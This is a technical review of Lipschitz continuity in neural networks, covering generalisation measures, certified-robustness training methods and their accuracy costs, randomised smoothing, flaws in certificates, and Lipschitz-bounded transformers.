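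The sharpness column shows the best measure in the study, which is based on how small a change to the weights can noticeably raise the training error. It measures sensitivity to the weights, but this is linked to sensitivity to the input. For a fully connected first layer $W_1$ and a single output, the chain rule gives

$$\|\nabla_xf\|_2\le\frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\|_F,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. A network whose output is insensitive to its first-layer weights at some input therefore also has a small slope there, unless those weights are large.

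### Why larger norms went with smaller gaps

A theory of how spectral norms change during training suggests an explanation for the negative correlations. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, a doctoral thesis, models stochastic gradient descent as a continuous process with random noise. As the 2026 review summarises it, the spectral norm $\sigma$ of a layer changes over a short time $dt$ by

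$$\frac{d\sigma}{\sigma}=(\mu+\kappa)\,dt+\text{random fluctuation}.$$

$\mu$ is the effect of the average gradient, and $\kappa$ comes from the randomness of the batches. The noise term $\kappa$ is never negative, and a layer with a single unit illustrates why. If its incoming weights are $(3,0)$, its norm is 3. A random step of 0.5 up or down gives $(3,0.5)$ or $(3,-0.5)$, and both have norm 3.04. Random steps along the vector cancel on average, but sideways steps always lengthen it.

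The noise term is proportional to the learning rate, and smaller batches also increase it. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, higher learning rates and smaller batches usually gave smaller gaps. Noise could therefore enlarge the norms and shrink the gap at the same time, which would produce the negative correlations even if large norms did not improve generalisation. Dropout, another source of noise, fits the same pattern. This explanation is an inference from the two works, and an experiment would have to vary the noise and the norms separately to confirm it.

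Luo and colleagues conclude from $\kappa\ge0$ that the bound increases irreversibly. This doesn't follow, because $\mu$ can be negative and outweigh $\kappa$, for example under strong weight decay.

They also report that noisier labels lead to a lower spectral bound, whereas Bartlett and colleagues found a higher product of spectral norms with random labels. The stage of training may explain the difference. Noisy labels weaken the average gradient, which slows the growth of the norms, but a network trained until it fits those labels exactly may need larger norms.

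### Looking for the worst failure

An average correlation can hide cases in which a measure fails completely. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) therefore judges each measure by its worst case. It compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using pairs of configurations that differ in one respect, such as two layers against three. Each configuration has ten training runs, which gives 100 comparisons per pair. A measure's error is the share of these comparisons in which it predicts the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap. The paper discards differences too small to distinguish from noise.

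Across more than 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one pair of configurations. The spectral measures also did poorly on average, as in the earlier study, while the path norm again did well. Most measures predicted the effect of more training data. The effect of width was much harder to predict, partly because it was so small. Only 328 of the 4,000 pairs that varied width showed a difference beyond the noise.

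The worst case is a harsh test for a measure meant as a rough guide, and it depends on which settings the experimenter includes. But a causal theory of generalisation shouldn't predict the wrong direction every time in an ordinary setting. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025; unrelated to the critique of certificates with the same main title) describes a related problem, in which small changes in training can greatly change a measure's value while barely affecting the network's performance.

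### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the bounds can rise with more training data, even though the generalisation gap usually shrinks. The bounds have $\sqrt n$ in the denominator, but the norms in the numerator come from the trained network and can also grow with the dataset. With four times as many examples, $\sqrt n$ doubles, so the bound rises if $S/\gamma$ more than doubles.

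Dziugaite and colleagues found the same behaviour in some bounds that use Frobenius norms, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Such bounds predict the wrong direction for one of the best-established effects in machine learning.

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that better norms may not solve the problem. Most of these bounds rely on uniform convergence, which requires training and test error to be close for every classifier in some set at once. In an artificial example where this fails, the set contains all the classifiers that are wrong on exactly $n$ inputs and right on the infinitely many others. Each has a test error of zero. But for any training set of $n$ examples, one of these classifiers gets every example wrong, so its training error is 1. Uniform convergence over this set therefore can't guarantee a gap below 1 between training and test error.

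They construct linear classifiers and neural networks for which gradient descent leads to a similar problem. Even when only the trained classifiers with test error below $\varepsilon$ are considered, two-sided uniform convergence can't bound the generalisation gap by anything smaller than $1-\varepsilon$. These examples show that a classifier can generalise very well even when the bound is useless. They are specially built, so they don't prove that every spectral bound must fail on photographs.

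### Slopes measured at the data

The evidence is more favourable when researchers measure the slope near real inputs. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets and measured the average Jacobian norm at test images. Networks with smaller norms tended to generalise better. Random labels and full-batch training, which make generalisation worse, were associated with larger norms, and data augmentation with smaller ones.

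They used the Jacobian of the class probabilities, not the logits, so confidence may explain part of the correlation. With two classes, the slope of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the slope of the margin. If the margin has the same slope at two inputs, the probability is about 24 times steeper where the network is 60% confident than where it is 99% confident. Uncertain predictions are also more often wrong, so the Jacobian norm could predict errors even if the logits were equally steep everywhere.

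Jiang and colleagues also object that the study examined only the correlation of a few measures with generalisation. In their own study, which includes a measure labelled the input-gradient norm, they scored each measure from 0 to 1 on how informative it is about which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap, after accounting for up to two of the training settings. The input-gradient norm scored 0.043, the product of spectral norms 0.042, the best sharpness measure 0.054 and a random measure about 0.0004. By this test, the slope near the data is informative, but no more so than the product of spectral norms. The score ignores the direction of the relationship, however, so it doesn't show whether smaller gradients went with smaller gaps.

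As a network gets wider, its test error often falls, rises to a peak near the size at which it can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found that a Lipschitz constant estimated from the data also rises and then falls as width increases, in strong correlation with the test error.

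Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 training labels are pure noise with variance 1, and the model has $p$ independent Gaussian features, also with variance 1. When several models fit the data equally well, we choose the one with the smallest weights. Standard formulas give the expected values.

| Number of features | Mean squared slope | Mean squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|
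| 50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 98 | 98 | 99 |
| 102 | 100 | 101 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 1.11 |

When the model has about as many features as examples, few choices of weights fit the noise, and those weights are very large. With 1,000 features, the model can spread the fit over many small weights. Similarly, the universal law of robustness allows larger networks to fit noisy labels with a smaller slope. The error in this regression always equals the squared slope plus 1, but only because the labels don't depend on the inputs. If they did, a model with zero slope would miss that dependence.

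Khromov and Singh (2024), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared two estimates of the Lipschitz constant. The lower is the largest Jacobian norm at sampled inputs, and the upper is the product of layer norms. Both estimates rose during training and showed double descent as width increased. Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower estimate is remarkably faithful to the true constant.

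Their finding on width makes the negative correlations in the larger study, by Jiang and colleagues, less puzzling. The upper estimate can follow test error when only width changes and the networks pass through the peak. Jiang and colleagues used only networks large enough to fit the training data almost perfectly, and varied several settings that also change the noise in training. Their correlation for width was only −0.22.

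### Changing the slope directly

Correlations can't show whether a smaller slope *causes* better generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes with the smallest possible weight vector. A bound on its error rate grows with the length of that vector, and the length can predict the error well because it reflects how far apart the classes are. But the length is an effect of the data and the training method. Changing it alone doesn't change the error rate, since multiplying the vector by ten after training leaves every prediction the same.

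Slope penalties change the slope during training, so they are a better test of cause and effect. When Hoffman and colleagues made the Jacobian norm on MNIST thirty times smaller, accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. Bietti and colleagues trained on at most 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that penalising the logits' gradient beat weight decay in every setting they repeated.

Jiang and colleagues warn that a penalty can fail to improve generalisation even if the measure it penalises matters. The penalty may make optimisation harder, or it may add little because training already keeps the measure small. The second doesn't explain the MNIST result, since the penalty lowered the slope so much. More likely, the unpenalised network had little room for improvement because it was already 98.9% accurate.

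Gouk and colleagues gained six points on CIFAR-100 by constraining spectral norms, which is also compatible with the negative correlations. Their constraint lowered the norms directly, while Jiang and colleagues changed the norms indirectly, through settings such as the learning rate. If training noise both enlarges the norms and improves generalisation, then among networks trained at different learning rates, those with larger norms will generalise better, even if constraining the norms helps at each learning rate.

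## What do Lipschitz guarantees cost in accuracy, and does scale reduce the cost?

Training for certified accuracy keeps a computable bound $L$ on the Lipschitz constant small while enlarging the margins. A test image with margin $M$ then has a certified radius of $M/(\sqrt2L)$, which takes one forward pass to compute.

Most papers report results at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, or about 0.14 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation within this radius can change one pixel value by up to 36 of its 255 levels, or every value in a CIFAR image by about two thirds of a level. An ordinary image file can't store the second change because it stores only whole levels.

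### Building the certificate into the loss

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proposed Lipschitz-margin training, which makes the loss depend on the certificate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, gives a form that subtracts $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$ from the correct logit before computing the cross-entropy, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius to certify. For $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=36/255$, the amount subtracted is 0.20. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't help an uncertified image, because $L$ and the amount subtracted also grow tenfold.

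Globally robust networks (GloRo), which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, add an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the second-highest logit plus $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$. Suppose $L=1$, $\varepsilon=36/255$ and the two highest logits are 2.0 and 1.9. The extra class scores about 2.1, which is higher than 2.0, so the prediction is not certified. If the second logit were 1.5, the extra class would score about 1.7 and the prediction would be certified. Ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, trains the network to be both correct and certified.

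Later losses differ in how much weight they give to images that already have large margins. Prach and Lampert (2022) divide the logits by a temperature $t$ before the softmax. A high temperature keeps rewarding extra margin on images that the network already classifies correctly. Brau and colleagues note that this improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. Lai and colleagues instead reduce the loss on images with large margins, so that training concentrates on the rest. On CIFAR-100, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284.

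### Layers that preserve length

The radius also depends on how tight the bound $L$ is. Orthogonal matrices help because all their singular values are 1. The product of the layers' norms is then exactly 1, and no layer needs to stretch a direction that another has shrunk. Parseval training pushes the singular values towards 1 but doesn't guarantee that they reach it. Newer methods build an orthogonal matrix from parameters that training can change freely.

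The block reflector of Lai and colleagues is one such construction. It takes any matrix $V$ with independent columns and fewer columns than rows, and forms

$$W=I-2P,\qquad P=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

$P$ projects vectors onto the space that the columns of $V$ span, so $P^\top=P$ and $P^2=P$. Therefore $W^\top W=I-4P+4P^2=I$, which makes $W$ orthogonal. For example, $V=(1,2)^\top$ gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\-0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

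which reverses the vector $(1,2)$ and leaves $(2,-1)$ alone. If a training step changes $V$ to $(1.1,1.9)^\top$, $W$ becomes a different reflection and its norm is still 1. No single reflection rotates every vector by 90 degrees, but two in succession can.

For an image, the layer has to do this for a whole convolution:

1. A Fourier transform converts each channel of the image into frequencies. A convolution then acts on each frequency separately, multiplying the vector of channel values by a small matrix.
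2. The layer builds each of these matrices with the formula above, so none of them changes a vector's length.
3. The inverse transform returns the result to pixels. The two transforms together preserve lengths, so the convolution does too.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids both the Fourier transforms and the construction of $W$. It starts with orthogonal matrices and multiplies them by a slight rotation at each training step, which keeps them orthogonal. The network shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel instead of applying filters, and this preserves length because it only moves values. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. The activation applies the absolute value, which norm-limited ReLU networks could not represent, to three quarters of the channels.

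### Five years of results

The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Hu and colleagues report for networks trained without generated images. The first six methods build layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, each in a different way. LiResNet instead estimates the layers' norms and penalises their product.

| Year | Method | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10, clean | 36/255 | 108/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | 36/255 |
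|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 | 43.3 | 29.2 |
| 2021 | SOC | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 36.0 | 47.8 | 34.8 |
| 2022 | LOT | 18 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 36.3 | 48.8 | 35.2 |
| 2022 | CPL | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.0 | 47.8 | 33.4 |
| 2022 | AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 43.7 | 33.7 |
| 2023 | SLL | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 | 47.8 | 36.7 |
| 2023 | LiResNet | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 | 53.0 | 40.2 |
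| 2025 | BRONet (block reflectors) | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 | 54.3 | 40.2 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt, small | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 41.3 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt, large | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 57.4 | 44.1 |

Certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on CIFAR-100. The loss in clean accuracy is still large, especially with more classes. The ordinary wide residual networks in the Parseval experiments reached 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 79.7% on CIFAR-100, 11 and 22 points more than the large LipNeXt.

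ImageNet was long the main weakness of these methods. The next table includes one network that Lai and colleagues trained with two million extra images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 98 million | no | 47.3 | 35.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
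| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet images correctly, 19 points more than the largest certified network, even though that network is much larger. In the table, the extra images let BRONet certify slightly more images than a LipNeXt with twelve times as many parameters, although the LipNeXt was more accurate on clean images.

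### Generated images, larger networks and better layers

Generated images account for much of the recent progress on the CIFAR datasets. The table shows accuracy without and with four million generated images for CIFAR-10 and one million for CIFAR-100.

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 81.0 → 87.0 | 69.8 → 78.1 | 53.0 → 61.0 | 40.2 → 48.4 |
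| BRONet | 81.6 → 87.2 | 70.6 → 78.3 | 54.3 → 61.6 | 40.2 → 49.1 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0 → 88.2 | 73.2 → 79.2 | 57.4 → 62.1 | 44.1 → 51.2 |

The choice of layer matters little by comparison. Lai and colleagues trained networks of the same design with seven kinds of layer, using generated images and the same loss for all of them. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.4% to 49.1% on CIFAR-100. This spread partly reflects depth, because some layers needed so much memory that their networks had only two or six of them instead of twelve. Penalising the layers' norms, without any orthogonal construction, came within 0.2 points of the block reflector on both datasets.

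On ImageNet, the same researchers added their changes to LiResNet one at a time. The new loss raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points, then a change to the downsampling and the block reflectors each added another 0.5 points.

Brau and colleagues report a finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. Adding four million generated images to the original 50,000 amounts to more than six doublings, which at that rate would add over 30 points, but the actual gain was 6 to 8. Generated images probably help less than real ones because the generator was itself trained on a limited set. The gain per doubling may also shrink as the dataset grows.

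Enlarging a network helps only if there is enough data. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2 points but lowered it at 108/255 by 2.6. Certified accuracy fell when Hu and colleagues scaled the network up further, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. A 512-million-parameter version trained with generated images reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255, the best CIFAR-10 results among these networks. On CIFAR-100 it reached 63.6% clean accuracy and 55.2% certified accuracy at the same radius.

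A more systematic test of model size used 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at a radius of 1. Each doubling of the parameter count, from 64 million to 1 billion, raised certified accuracy by between 1.6 and 2.0 points, taking it from 22.9% to 30.0%. The gains showed no sign of slowing over this range.

On the full dataset, however, doubling the parameters from 1 to 2 billion raised clean accuracy by only 1.1 points for the network trained to certify a radius of 36/255. If each further doubling added as much, matching the ResNet-50's accuracy would take 17 more doublings, or about 260 trillion parameters. Two networks can't establish a trend, but size alone seems unlikely to remove the accuracy loss soon.

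### Does the cost come from the constraint or the loss?

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that the drop in accuracy comes from the loss function and its temperature, not from the Lipschitz constraint. They start from the observation, repeated by Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, that dividing the logits of any $L$-Lipschitz classifier by $L$ makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction or certified radius. A Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore does not by itself reduce accuracy.

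A small example shows how the temperature decides between accuracy and radius. Suppose that nine out of ten training examples are at $x=0$ and belong to class A, while the tenth is at $x=0.1$ and belongs to class B. Let $f$ be the logit gap in favour of A, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Because of this limit, $f$ can fall by at most 0.1 between the two inputs. The best function for the loss $\log(1+e^{-M/t})$, where $M$ is the margin, depends on $t$:

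| Temperature | Margin at $x=0$ | Margin at $x=0.1$ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.21 | −2.11 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.061 | 0.039 | 100% | 0% |

With the high temperature, training gives nine examples a large margin by letting the network misclassify the tenth. Below a temperature of about 0.035, the network classifies all ten correctly, but their margins are too small to certify. The constraint is the same in both rows. No loss could make the network classify all ten correctly and certifiably at 36/255, because the two classes are only 0.1 apart.

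The published results partly support this account. The strongest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt once to certify a radius of 36/255 and once to certify a radius of 1. Clean accuracy was 57.0% with the smaller radius and 41.0% with the larger. Both networks have the same architecture and Lipschitz constant, so the constraint can't explain the 16-point difference. AOL and CPL show a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10. AOL is 7 points less accurate than CPL on clean images but 16 points better at 108/255. The two also use different layers, so the loss function may not be the only reason.

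Accuracy depends on network size and training data, not just the loss. With the same type of loss, the larger LipNeXt was 3.5 points more accurate than the smaller one on clean CIFAR-10 images, and training on generated images added another 3.2 points. Even if a decision boundary can be represented in principle, a network of limited size may not learn it from limited data. A direct test of the loss's effect would be to train LipNeXt on ImageNet at a low temperature with no handicap and measure how much of the 19-point gap to the ResNet-50 disappears.

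Lai and colleagues give a different explanation, that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to enlarge every margin. They prove that the training loss is at least the error rate minus twice a measure of capacity, leaving out a small statistical term. But their upper limit on this capacity is $L/\tau$ times the average length of the inputs, where $\tau$ is the margin at which the loss reaches zero. CIFAR images have an average length of nearly 30, so with $L=1$ and $\tau=0.2$ the limit is almost 150, and the theorem guarantees only that the loss is above some large negative number. Limited capacity may still be a problem, but this argument doesn't establish it.

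### Other ways to get robustness

Ordinary networks are much more accurate than 1-Lipschitz networks on clean images, but a tiny perturbation can make them fail. Brau and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, in which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on an image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, half of 36/255. The 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, but is certified up to a distance of 0.24.

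Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and returns the most common prediction. If the two leading classes would receive shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of infinitely many votes, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is

$$\frac\sigma2\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.5$ and two classes, a radius of 1 requires the winner to get about 97.7% of the votes.

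Smoothing is itself a Lipschitz method. Brau and colleagues explain that applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to each smoothed probability gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, however steep the underlying network is.

A smoothing certificate holds only with high probability because the true vote shares are unknown. Hu and colleagues put the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%. They add that certifying an image takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes, so most studies certify at most 1,000 test images.

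Randomised smoothing has done much better on ImageNet than Lipschitz networks. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 37% of test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, with 57% clean accuracy. The largest LipNeXt model certifies 22.4% at the same radius, with 41.0% clean accuracy. Unlike LipNeXt's figure, the smoothing figure is a statistical estimate rather than a proof, but the statistical uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference. Researchers have since improved smoothing by using diffusion models to remove the added noise before classification.

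Smoothing results for other norms are not comparable with these. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists an earlier method that certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes to all 3,072 numbers in an image, so this certificate guarantees an $\ell_2$ radius of only 0.009.

Adversarially trained networks have an even larger lead in accuracy, but no guarantee. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), who also used generated images, reported 84.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of $\ell_2$ size 128/255. The best LipNeXt model has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower limit, so the 29-point gap overstates the difference in robustness by an unknown amount. Testing LipNeXt with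 a strong attack at the same radius would help estimate that amount.

### When a certificate is wrong

The certified accuracies of Lipschitz networks are proven only if $L$ is a true upper bound, which is doubtful for some of the networks in the first table. SOC approximates an infinite series with a few terms, and Lai and colleagues found that LOT's iterative calculation lost orthogonality during training, so either layer can have a norm slightly above 1.

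Software errors can also invalidate robustness certificates. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the original GloRo software while writing a formally verified replacement. In one demonstration, the original software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

A correct proof about real numbers may not hold for a deployed network, because the network rounds every calculation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program. An adversary who controls a network's weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray's certifier accounts for rounding and takes milliseconds per image, but Murray tested it on dense networks, not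 large convolutional ones. Rounding matters more for LipNeXt, which trains with 16-bit numbers. If 64 successive matrices each had a norm 0.4% too large, the true bound would be 29% above the claimed one.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to certify because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each token, a piece of the input, with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on products of tokens. If the tokens are the single numbers $0$, $c$ and $-c$, and every weight matrix is 1, the first token's output changes at an initial rate of $(1+2c^2)/3$ as that token moves away from 0. This rate grows without limit as $c$ increases, from 67 at $c=10$ to 6,667 at $c=100$.

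Newhouse and colleagues made a Lipschitz bound possible by limiting the size of the token vectors and the norms of the weight matrices throughout training. They also removed layer normalisation, which has no useful Lipschitz bound, and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average. They trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text and measured how often the models predicted the next token correctly.

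| Network | Largest weight norm allowed | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens (billions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | no limit | none | 0.7 | 39.4% |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2% |
| Constrained | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 | 36.5% |
| Constrained | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 | 39.5% |

A Lipschitz bound of 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. Matching the baseline required four times as much training text and a bound of $10^{264}$. With that bound, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of roughly $10^{-263}$, far below the smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic.

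The true slope is probably much smaller than the bound. On a test batch, the largest value inside this network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the network was far from the worst case the bound allows. The weight limits also had a practical benefit unrelated to certificates, because without them the same architecture failed to train once layer normalisation was removed.

Small Lipschitz bounds reduced accuracy less on easier tasks. A transformer with two million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text and a lower loss than a standard baseline, which may have been poorly tuned. On CIFAR-10, a small fully connected network with a bound of 15 matched the 45% accuracy of one with a bound of 7,619, and it kept more of that accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks. But it was also less confident in the correct class before the attacks, so part of the lower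 bound came from smaller logits.

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For text, even a tight Lipschitz bound would not be enough, because it is stated in terms of distances between token vectors, and changing a single word can move a vector a long way. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead certified text classifiers, though not transformers, against a given number of character edits.
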